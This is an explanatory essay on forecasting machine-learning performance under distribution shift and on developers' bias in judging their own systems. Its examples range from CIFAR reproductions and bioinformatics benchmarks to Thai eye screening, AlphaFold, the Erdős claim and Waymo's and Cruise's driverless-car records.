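For a model with 95% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test, the agreement lines predict a score of about 89% on one reproduction and 88% on the other. The accuracy lines give 88% and 84%, so the first forecast is close and the second is about 4 points too high. A refined version of the method, which also uses each model's agreement with the others, had an average error of about 2 points or less on seven of the eight datasets where the linear relationship held.

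The third step lets a team see when it shouldn't trust the forecast. On breast tissue from a new hospital, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a team would have seen that the agreement points were scattered. The method was off by an average of 5.5 points there, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence.

The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. With other kinds of model, agreement and accuracy could each follow a line, but not the same one. Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, but Baek and colleagues found that saved copies from different stages of a single training run could be used instead. The accuracy estimates made this way had an average error of 2.2 percentage points on one CIFAR-10 reproduction and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

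Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal. Models can agree because they make the same mistake. If every model in the collection relies on chest tubes as a sign of disease, they could all wrongly classify an untreated patient as healthy, and their agreement would stay high while their accuracy fell.

### Why no method works for every change

No refinement can remove this weakness, because a model's accuracy can differ even when the inputs are the same. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. A shadow appears on the images of 180 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones. A model that diagnoses illness whenever an image shows a shadow is wrong about 20 ill patients and 80 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 90%.

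At a second hospital, half of the images show a shadow. One explanation is that half of the patients there are ill and that the illness looks the same as before. In that case, 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones out of every 1,000 have a shadow, and the model's accuracy is still 90%.

Another explanation is that shadows are more common for some other reason, and a patient with a shadow is exactly as likely to be ill as before. Previously, 180 of the 260 patients with a shadow were ill, or 69%, and 97% of patients without one were healthy. Under this explanation, the model's accuracy is the average of these two figures, about 83%.

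The images and the model's outputs are the same under both explanations, so any method that uses only this information must make the same forecast in both cases and be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Even with complete knowledge of the old setting and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one, a team can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if the team's assumptions also determine how likely each answer is for each new input. Those probabilities would also be enough to work out the best possible model for the new setting.

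The difficulty exists even when the setting does not change. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) assumes that training picks at random from all the rules that fit a set of labelled cases. The model's outputs on unlabelled cases then do not depend on which of these rules is correct, so an evaluator who sees only those outputs cannot tell how good the model is.

A team may have good reason to prefer one explanation. If doctors know that the second hospital is treating an outbreak of the illness, the first explanation is more plausible. But the machine-learning team may not have this medical knowledge and cannot get it from the images.

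A team that can get correct answers for a modest number of new cases can measure accuracy on them instead of choosing a forecasting method. For a given precision, the same number of cases is enough for any model and any setting. By a standard formula, 738 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 185 are enough for 10 points.

### Calibration and prediction sets in new conditions

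Some teams rely on the system's own confidence scores to tell when its answers may be wrong. This works if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Teams often improve calibration with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They choose that number using labelled cases from the old setting. In Garg and colleagues' tests on satellite images, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 33.5 points to 12.8. The remaining gap was still large, and it was about twice as large for new kinds of living things.

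The two hospitals show why calibration at one site doesn't guarantee calibration at another. A model calibrated at the first hospital gives a patient with a shadow a 69% chance of being ill. If the second hospital differs only in having more ill patients, 450 of the 500 patients with shadows there are ill, or 90%. If shadows are more common there for another reason, 69% is still right. No adjustment based on the images alone can be correct in both cases.

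Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. To guarantee at least 90%, a team could take 999 labelled cases, record the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each, and find the 100th lowest of these values. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least that high.

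If the new case comes from the same source, the probability the model gives to its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the lowest 100, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

In new conditions, the places in the ranking are no longer equally likely, so the guarantee does not apply. If 20% of cases come from a new condition in which the sets contain the right answer half the time, the overall figure falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. The 90% is also an average over the old conditions, so the sets may already have missed the right answer more often in rain than in dry weather.

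A team can count the answers in each set without labels, and a rise in the average count is a useful warning that the model's confidence has fallen. But a model that assigns high confidence to wrong answers will produce small sets that leave out the right one. If only the mix of familiar inputs has changed, the team can restore the guarantee by reweighting the old cases before choosing the cut-off. Reweighting needs old cases from every condition.

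## Whether skill and closeness make the team's estimate accurate

The forecasting methods in the previous section all depend on an assumption about how the new setting differs from the old one. Usually the team that built the system has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable, and people may disagree about whether the team is the best or the worst judge of this.

The team's estimate may be accurate because its engineers know things that appear in no test report, such as which versions failed and how, which data they discarded, and which results they never quite understood. Wharton's *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review* offers some evidence that such inside knowledge is valuable. It describes a study in which authors ranked their own papers. Over the next 16 months, the papers they ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest,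 a wider gap than between the papers reviewers scored highest and lowest. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but received only a middling score from reviewers. The result held after the researchers accounted for self-citations and conference promotion, which matters because authors may promote their favourites.

The argument against trusting the team's estimate is that people who build a system want it to work and tend to overrate it. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of psychological research, found that people's ratings of their own skill usually correlate only moderately or weakly with their performance, and that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than the person does. Chief executives were especially overconfident when they entered new markets or took on novel projects, for example by proposing acquisitions that lowered their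 company's share price. A team that takes its system to a new city is in a somewhat similar position, but running a company differs enough from testing software that the comparison is only suggestive.

### When developers compare their own methods with others

More direct evidence comes from computational biology, where research groups publish many competing methods for the same task. A group that introduces a method nearly always compares it with older ones, and other groups often repeat the comparison later. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) used these repeats in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* to measure how much developers' judgements differ from outsiders'.

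Buchka and colleagues studied methods for processing raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 places. Suppose one group publishes method A, and another later publishes method B with a test in which B beats A. A third group then publishes method C and compares it with both. The third group wants C to win but has no particular stake in whether B beats A, so its result for that pair is a neutral check on the second group's claim. Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both by the newer method's developers and by a neutral group. Because both kinds of comparison cover the same pairs, the general improvement of methods over the years cannot explain the difference between the developers' results and the outsiders'.

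They ran a second analysis that counted each test within a paper separately, which gave 28 pairs. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| What they counted | Newer method won, according to its developers | Newer method won, according to neutral groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

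If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons. They won 64.3%, so the field was making progress, but the developers' own tests made almost every new method look like an improvement.

Readers learn little from a developer's claim that a new method is better than an older one, because developers make that claim 94.7% of the time. Suppose the neutral comparisons are right and the newer method has a 64.3% chance of being better. Even if developers make the claim for every method that really is better, it raises that chance to only 0.643/0.947, or about 68%.

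The study was small and covered one narrow area of biology. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected developers to be optimistic, and some of the graphs he had to read were unclear. The study counted a narrow win the same as a large one. Neutral groups may also underrate a method because they don't know how to get the best out of it, but that would explain the gap only if they handled the newer method worse than the older one.

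Other surveys have found much the same pattern. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) examined 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. None of the papers reported that its method was good but not the best. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures. When papers used more than two, most of the methods did not come first on every measure. Stolovitzky helped develop the DREAM challenges, contests in which the organisers fix the test and developers submit entries, so he had some reason to favour outside assessment.

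*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) reports slightly milder results. It covers 43 papers that introduced a new classification method, none of which presented the method as worse than its competitors. But only about a third claimed the new method was more accurate in general. Another third or so claimed similar accuracy with some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that it performed about as well as existing methods. Of 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

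*Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* (Peters, Brenner and colleagues, 2018) points out that papers ranking their own method first cannot all be correct. Such papers can still be informative about methods that their teams did not build. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) recalls a meeting at which several speakers compared programs for matching short pieces of DNA to a reference sequence. Every table put the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second, so the writer could conclude only that Bowtie was the best.

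### When developers test their own model on new patients

Developers who compare methods have many chances to favour their own. The difference between developers and outsiders seems to be smaller when the claim is about one system, such as whether it will work at another hospital.

In their survey of heart models, Wessler and colleagues also compared validations by a model's own authors with 849 validations by people who had no part in developing it. The table shows how much better the results were when a model's own authors ran the validation, in percentage points of the model's original margin above chance, with 95% confidence intervals.

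| Who ran the validation | Number | Advantage before adjustment | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's authors, in the paper that introduced it | 204 | 9.8 (5.4 to 14.2) | 5.5 (−0.8 to 11.9) |
| At least one of its authors, in a later paper | 94 | 7.3 (−1.2 to 15.8) | 5.1 (−4.2 to 14.4) |

For a model with an original AUC of 0.77, an advantage of 9.8 points equals about 0.026 in AUC. After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for how similar the new patients were to the original ones and for other features of the studies, the advantage shrank to about 0.015 and could have been due to chance. Authors who include a validation in their first paper probably tend to use patients who resemble the originals. The larger losses among distantly related patients, however, remained after the same adjustment.

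Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, likewise found only a small difference between developers' and outsiders' results. They followed 127 new models, of which 32 had at least one external validation and 22 had one by entirely different authors. The median AUC fell by 0.04 when the validation involved some of the original authors and by 0.05 when it did not. Since most of the loss appeared even when developers tested their own models, the new setting seems to matter more than who runs the test. However, the samples are small, and outsiders may choose different models to test than developers do.

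These results are fairly reassuring about teams that test their system on new patients. They are less informative about teams that only predict the result of such a test, because neither study measured how accurate developers' predictions were. Those teams also lack the check that comes from running the model on another hospital's records, which can show that their expectations were wrong.

### How honest work produces inflated results

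A team can overrate its system without being dishonest, and one cause is its choice of test data. Buchka and colleagues note that authors tend to use datasets from contexts they know, and that later studies may include types of data the authors never anticipated. A team that has worked for years with one hospital's scans will have designed its system around the peculiarities of those scans. When it looks for a "hard" test, it will probably think of difficulties it has already met.

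Bugs can have a similar effect. Developers who get a poor result for their own method usually look for a mistake in the code, but may accept a poor result for a competitor's method without checking. Suppose five bugs in a program each raise its test score by one point and five others each lower it by one point, so that they cancel out. If the team investigates whenever the score is disappointing, it may fix four of the bugs that lower the score and only one that raises it. The score is then three points too high, even though every fix was correct.

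Teams also try several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. If k versions are all equally good, with true accuracy p, and the team tests each on n independent cases, the expected score of the winner is roughly

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c depends on the number of versions. It is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.5 for a hundred. With a true accuracy of 80% and 400 test cases, the best of ten versions will score about 83% and the best of a hundred about 85%. The extra points are luck, and they will disappear on new cases. In practice a team usually tests all its versions on the same cases, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller.

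Reusing a test set over months or years produces the same problem more gradually. Each time a team looks at its test score and changes the system in response, the team learns a little about that test. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to early genetic studies that tested so many possible links between genes and diseases that some appeared by chance. The DREAM challenges limit the problem by restricting the number of entries each team can submit.

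For some years, many researchers worried that this had happened on a large scale to the standard image tests, because thousands of people had tuned their models on the same pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

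The pattern across models suggests that these drops came from a change in the data rather than from overuse of the old tests. If researchers had been learning the quirks of the old pictures, gains on the old test should have brought smaller gains on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. This difference, too subtle for the makers of the new tests to prevent, lowered accuracy by more than ten points, while reusing the old tests did much less harm than people had feared.

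This is less reassuring for a team with a small private test set. The ImageNet test that researchers generally used has 50,000 pictures. By the formula above, choosing the best of ten versions that are each 80% accurate raises the measured accuracy by only about 0.3 points on a test of that size, compared with about 3 points on 400 cases.

Leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data, is a more serious error. Livesey and Marsh (2022), in *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, describe it in programs that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. Developers often test these programs on public databases of known variants, which may overlap with the data used to train them or their competitors. A program can then score well partly because its training data included some of the answers. Livesey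 and Marsh recommend testing against laboratory experiments that measure the effects of thousands of variants, most of which appear in no earlier dataset.

Large pretrained models make leakage harder to rule out, because the team that adapts one may not know what its supplier trained it on. Schwartz and colleagues add that test cases can share laboratory systems or experimental conditions with the training data even when no case appears in both. The test may therefore be too easy even after the team removes every duplicate.

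Incentives affect all of these choices. Norel and colleagues write that journals force researchers to be "judge, jury and executioner" by requiring them to compare their own method with others. Buchka and colleagues ask editors and reviewers to accept methods that are not the best at everything, because researchers who fear rejection have a reason to leave out weak results. They also acknowledge that some bias would remain even in an ideal world, because researchers will always know their own method better than its competitors.

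### What people can tell about their own competence

A team's inside knowledge can be valuable even when its overall estimate is too high, and research on how well people know their own abilities helps to explain why. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a self-assessment can be accurate. A doctor who expects to misdiagnose 10% of patients and does so is well calibrated, in the same sense as a model whose stated probabilities are right. A doctor who correctly thinks she is better at diabetes than at thyroid problems has good resolution, which means she can tell her stronger areas from her weaker ones.

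A team's estimates can have good resolution but poor calibration. Suppose a team expects its vehicle to fail on 0.1% of dry trips and 1% of wet ones, when the true rates are 1% and 10%. The team is right that rain is more dangerous, but both estimates are ten times too low. Its ranking of the two conditions would help it decide what to test, but relying on its predicted failure rates would be dangerous.

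The study of citations measured something close to resolution, because authors only had to rank their own papers against one another. An author who overrated all of them could still have ranked them correctly. In the comparisons of new and old methods, developers have to rank their own work against somebody else's, which is harder to do impartially.

Fraundorf and colleagues found that people's confidence is a reasonable but imperfect guide to both kinds of accuracy. In experiments that let people skip questions, they tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. Doctors' self-assessments also predict their measured performance, but only weakly to moderately, and doctors often err towards overconfidence. One suggested reason is that they often don't learn of their mistakes, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die.

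People cannot directly inspect the quality of their knowledge, so they judge it from clues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. These clues can mislead, since something that feels familiar just after study may be forgotten later. When people predict straight after studying something whether they will remember it, the correlation between their predictions and their later results is 0.42. If they wait before predicting, it rises to 0.75. An engineer who has just spent a year on a system will easily imagine it working, but that ease is weak evidence about how it will behave in conditions she has not tested.

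Sound reasoning can also make a team too confident. Suppose that a third of all systems never fail in their first year, a third have a 40% chance of failing and a third have an 80% chance, and that no team knows which kind it has. About 60 systems in every 100 will get through the year without a failure, and about 33 of those will belong to the best group, so a team with a clean record can reasonably put the chance that its system is in the best third at 56%. About 60% of teams would therefore be justified in thinking that their system is probably in the top third, but nearly half of those teams would be wrong, because a one-year record is too short to distinguish the best systems from weaker ones that happened not to fail.

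### When experience makes intuition reliable

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each was right.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert notices is linked in a stable way to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to recognise the early signs of infection, because the signs recur and she soon finds out which babies were ill. Someone who predicts a share price many years ahead has neither advantage. An expert's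 confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the conditions are met.

Feedback can even mislead people when their own actions affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients he suspected. Each new case made him more confident in his judgement. A team faces a similar risk if its system influences the records the team later uses to check it.

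Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can be expert in some parts of a job and not in others, and may not notice where the expertise stops. This is probably the best explanation of how a skilled team can be right about its system for years and then wrong about a new setting. The team has stable conditions and frequent feedback where the system normally operates. It may have neither in a new setting, but making the judgement may feel no different.

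By this account, a team's forecast about a new place deserves more trust if the team has made and checked many earlier forecasts of the same kind. Seniority and technical brilliance are poor grounds for trusting it. A company that has opened in ten cities and recorded its predictions each time may have real expertise in opening in cities, whereas one that has driven a hundred million miles in a single city has expertise only in that city.

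### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Google developed a model that detects this damage in photographs of the back of the eye, and worked with Thailand's screening programme to test it. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran the model on about 25,000 stored photographs of Thai patients (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, 2019). It found 97% of the patients who needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, and wrongly flagged only slightly more of the healthy patients. This was much stronger evidence of how the model would perform in Thailand than a test on American patients would have been.

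The study used only photographs that were good enough to grade. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe what happened when nurses began using the system. Only two of the 11 clinics they visited had a screening room that staff could darken, which helps the pupils open wide enough for a clear picture. Nurses put 1,838 images through the system in its first six months, and it rejected 21% as unfit to grade. Patients without a usable image were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

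The engineers had thoroughly tested whether the model could read a good photograph, and had received prompt feedback on this. They had much less experience of the dark rooms, queues and internet connections in provincial clinics. Reading good photographs more accurately would not have helped the patients whose photographs the system rejected.

A later study supports the team's original confidence in the model itself. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease, and retina specialists who looked at the same images found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The team's estimate of the model's accuracy therefore held up reasonably well in live use, but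 the team could not have estimated from stored photographs how often the clinics would produce an image the model could read.

Google employees led the fieldwork in the clinics that revealed these problems, and they published what they found. Their closeness to the system did not stop them from seeing its weaknesses once they went to look, and it probably helped them understand why the images were failing.

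### OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom replied that this was a serious misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant that he personally did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, which was useful literature searching, but other mathematicians had solved the problems, in some cases many years before. Weil deleted the post.

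OpenAI's staff included accomplished mathematicians. The mistake came from misreading a one-word label on Bloom's website, and had little to do with how well the staff understood their model. Judging whether a result is new requires knowing the literature on that particular problem, and training language models gives no feedback on such judgements. Bloom could correct the claim almost at once because he had written the label.

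The episode was poor evidence of what such models would later do. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously. GPT-5.2 produced the argument, and a system made by the company Harmonic turned it into a form a computer could check line by line. Mathematicians then searched for earlier solutions and found only similar results. Models have solved other Erdős problems since. The staff who made the October claim misjudged what their model had done, and people who took the correction as proof that it could not solve such problems were soon wrong too.

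The January result was more credible mainly because a computer program had verified the proof and outside mathematicians had looked for earlier work. Neither check relied on an AI company's opinion of its own model.

### AlphaFold's blind test

An outside test bore out the DeepMind team's confidence in AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The test was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, its organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the real structures. A developer cannot choose favourable cases, adjust the measure or test repeatedly until the score improves.

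At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold's second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure of accuracy. Scores of around 90 are roughly comparable with the results of laboratory methods. Its results were so far ahead of the rest that Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, wanted a further check. He gave the contestants a microbial protein whose structure could not have leaked, because nobody knew it. His own laboratory had failed to determine it for about ten years. AlphaFold's prediction let his group interpret its old measurements within half an hour.

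DeepMind's team had unusually good conditions for developing sound judgement. Proteins fold according to the same physics everywhere, and the team could test its ideas on well over 100,000 known structures. It had also entered the previous contest, in 2018, and seen how an earlier version of its system performed on new proteins. Few teams that deploy a system in a hospital or a city have had so many chances to check their expectations against the truth.

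AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of each part of its predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compared these estimates with the real accuracy on more than 10,000 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data ended, and found a correlation of 0.76. Users could therefore often tell which parts of a prediction to rely on, although the estimates were far from perfect.

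AlphaFold's success in the contest did not extend to every kind of protein. Laboratories have historically concentrated on certain protein families. Schwartz and colleagues report that, at one time, more than 70% of newly determined structures were at least 95% similar in sequence to ones already known. They say AI models are still not biologically accurate for families with few known structures, such as the receptors insects use to smell. A biologist who studies those receptors would need laboratory results for them before trusting AlphaFold because of its record with other proteins.

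## Driverless cars entering new cities

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other American cities. Each time, its staff had to judge whether cars that drove well in the earlier cities were ready for the new one. Few teams have made this kind of judgement so often or have so many results to check it against.

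### What Waymo tests again

According to Webb, Smith and colleagues' *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo enters a new place gradually. People drive the cars first, and then the software drives with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo removes the operator only after deciding that a particular version of the system is ready for that place, kind of service and model of car. By September 2020 the software had driven more than 20 million miles in over 25 cities, but only 74,000 of those miles without an operator.

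Engineers check whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys the rules of the road. They analyse hazards in advance, test difficult scenarios and replay recorded drives in simulation. When an operator takes over on the road, the engineers simulate what the car would have done without the intervention.

*How we ensure the Waymo Driver operates safely in San Francisco* (2022) describes Waymo's preparations for driverless service in the city. The company had driven there for a decade and already ran a driverless service in Arizona, but in 2021 its software still drove another 2.7 million miles in San Francisco with specialists at the wheel. Engineers tested the steering on hills and narrow streets, and the sensors in fog, strong winds and sand blowing off Ocean Beach. A rule such as "always stay at least 40 cm from any other object" does not work where a car has to squeeze between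 a double-parked truck and oncoming traffic, so Waymo developed more flexible behaviour for tight gaps. It also updated its hardware and software for fog and adjusted how its cars pick people up on busy streets.

Waymo mainly carried over its testing methods from Arizona and its experience with those methods. The company was also introducing new sensors and a new car model, so the 2.7 million miles tested the new equipment as well as driving in the new city. The post gives no failure rates and doesn't specify what result would have stopped the launch.

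The company makes the decision internally. Webb and colleagues describe a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also describes a steering committee and twelve acceptance criteria. It acknowledges that each new place brings new uncertainty, and treats crash data collected after a launch as a check on predictions made beforehand.

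Outsiders can check very little before a launch. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report by San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), explains that in California a company names the conditions its vehicle can handle and itself certifies that the vehicle is safe in them. State regulators set no minimum standard of performance. They publish some testing figures on collisions, mileage and disengagements, but only once a year. After launch, companies must report crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but they do not have to report how far their cars drove.

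### Waymo's crash record by city

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so its crash rates can be calculated. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, humans | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, humans |
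|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (95% interval about 79% to 85%). It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is a 95% reduction (95% interval about 85% to 99%). For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 77% to 85%. These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

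The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ between cities. Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, and chance alone could explain differences of that size. This is good evidence that a driverless system can keep its performance when it moves to a new city. However, Waymo chose these cities and tested in them first, and none of them gets much snow.

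The absence of serious-injury crashes is weaker evidence of safety in the newer cities. Atlanta had none in 8.6 million miles, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Austin the upper limit is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and mileage from the same counties, counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police.

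Adjusting the human crash rate for where the cars drive can change whether a fleet looks safer than human drivers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work at Waymo, cites a study of one company's early testing in San Francisco. The company tested in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove in areas where the human crash rate was more than 30% above that average. A fleet that crashed as often as the county average would therefore count as more dangerous than human drivers in the same areas before the launch, and about 23% safer after it. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human mileage.

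### Independent analyses of the same crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

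The results varied more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the study's average rate, so the result is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with them in Austin. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. It covers all police-reportable crashes in earlier years, while Waymo's 90% figure covers injuries up to 2026, so they can both be right. But a city official who cares about every collision would see a smaller advantage for Waymo than one who cares only about injuries.

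Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. Those descriptions can be misleading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the same federal reports from the companies' descriptions alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven of these as such.

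Jang also found that empty cars account for part of the apparent safety gain. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes involving human drivers. When he counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

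Other critics object to the human drivers with whom Waymo is compared. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes an insurance study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Infobae also quotes Koopman's complaint that such overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures.

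### How far four cities predict a fifth

An insurer that has to price Waymo's service in Miami needs a forecast before there are any results from Miami. Jang's pricing paper tackles this problem with 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. His model estimates each city's crash rate partly from the city's own record and partly from the average of all the cities. In the simplest version, the weight on the city's own record is

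Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

where n is the number of crashes in the city and τ is the between-setting spread, here measured on a logarithmic scale. If city rates typically differ by about 10%, τ is about 0.1, and a city with 50 crashes gets a weight of one third. A city where the cars have not yet driven has no crashes, so the weight is zero and the forecast comes entirely from elsewhere.

In the full analysis, the four cities' own records received weights of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. Estimates that shared information between cities predicted the results for a city left out of the analysis far better than estimates that treated each city separately, which supports the idea that experience in one city carries over to another.

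Four cities give a poor estimate of τ, the spread between cities, so it is much less clear how far a new city might differ from the average. When Jang used a standard, fairly vague assumption about τ, the forecasts for hypothetical new cities covered several orders of magnitude. He had to assume a smaller spread to get usable ranges, so the forecasts' precision comes partly from that assumption.

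He also tried to measure how alike two cities are, using their road layouts, population, land use and human crash records. A company that says Miami is "like Phoenix" makes this sort of comparison informally. He calculated that about twelve cities would need driverless services before anyone could tell whether the measure improves the forecasts. Waymo operates in more than ten cities but publishes crash comparisons for only five.

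### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In 2023 California allowed both companies to offer paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits after the incident, which SFCTA calls the most serious driverless incident in the city.

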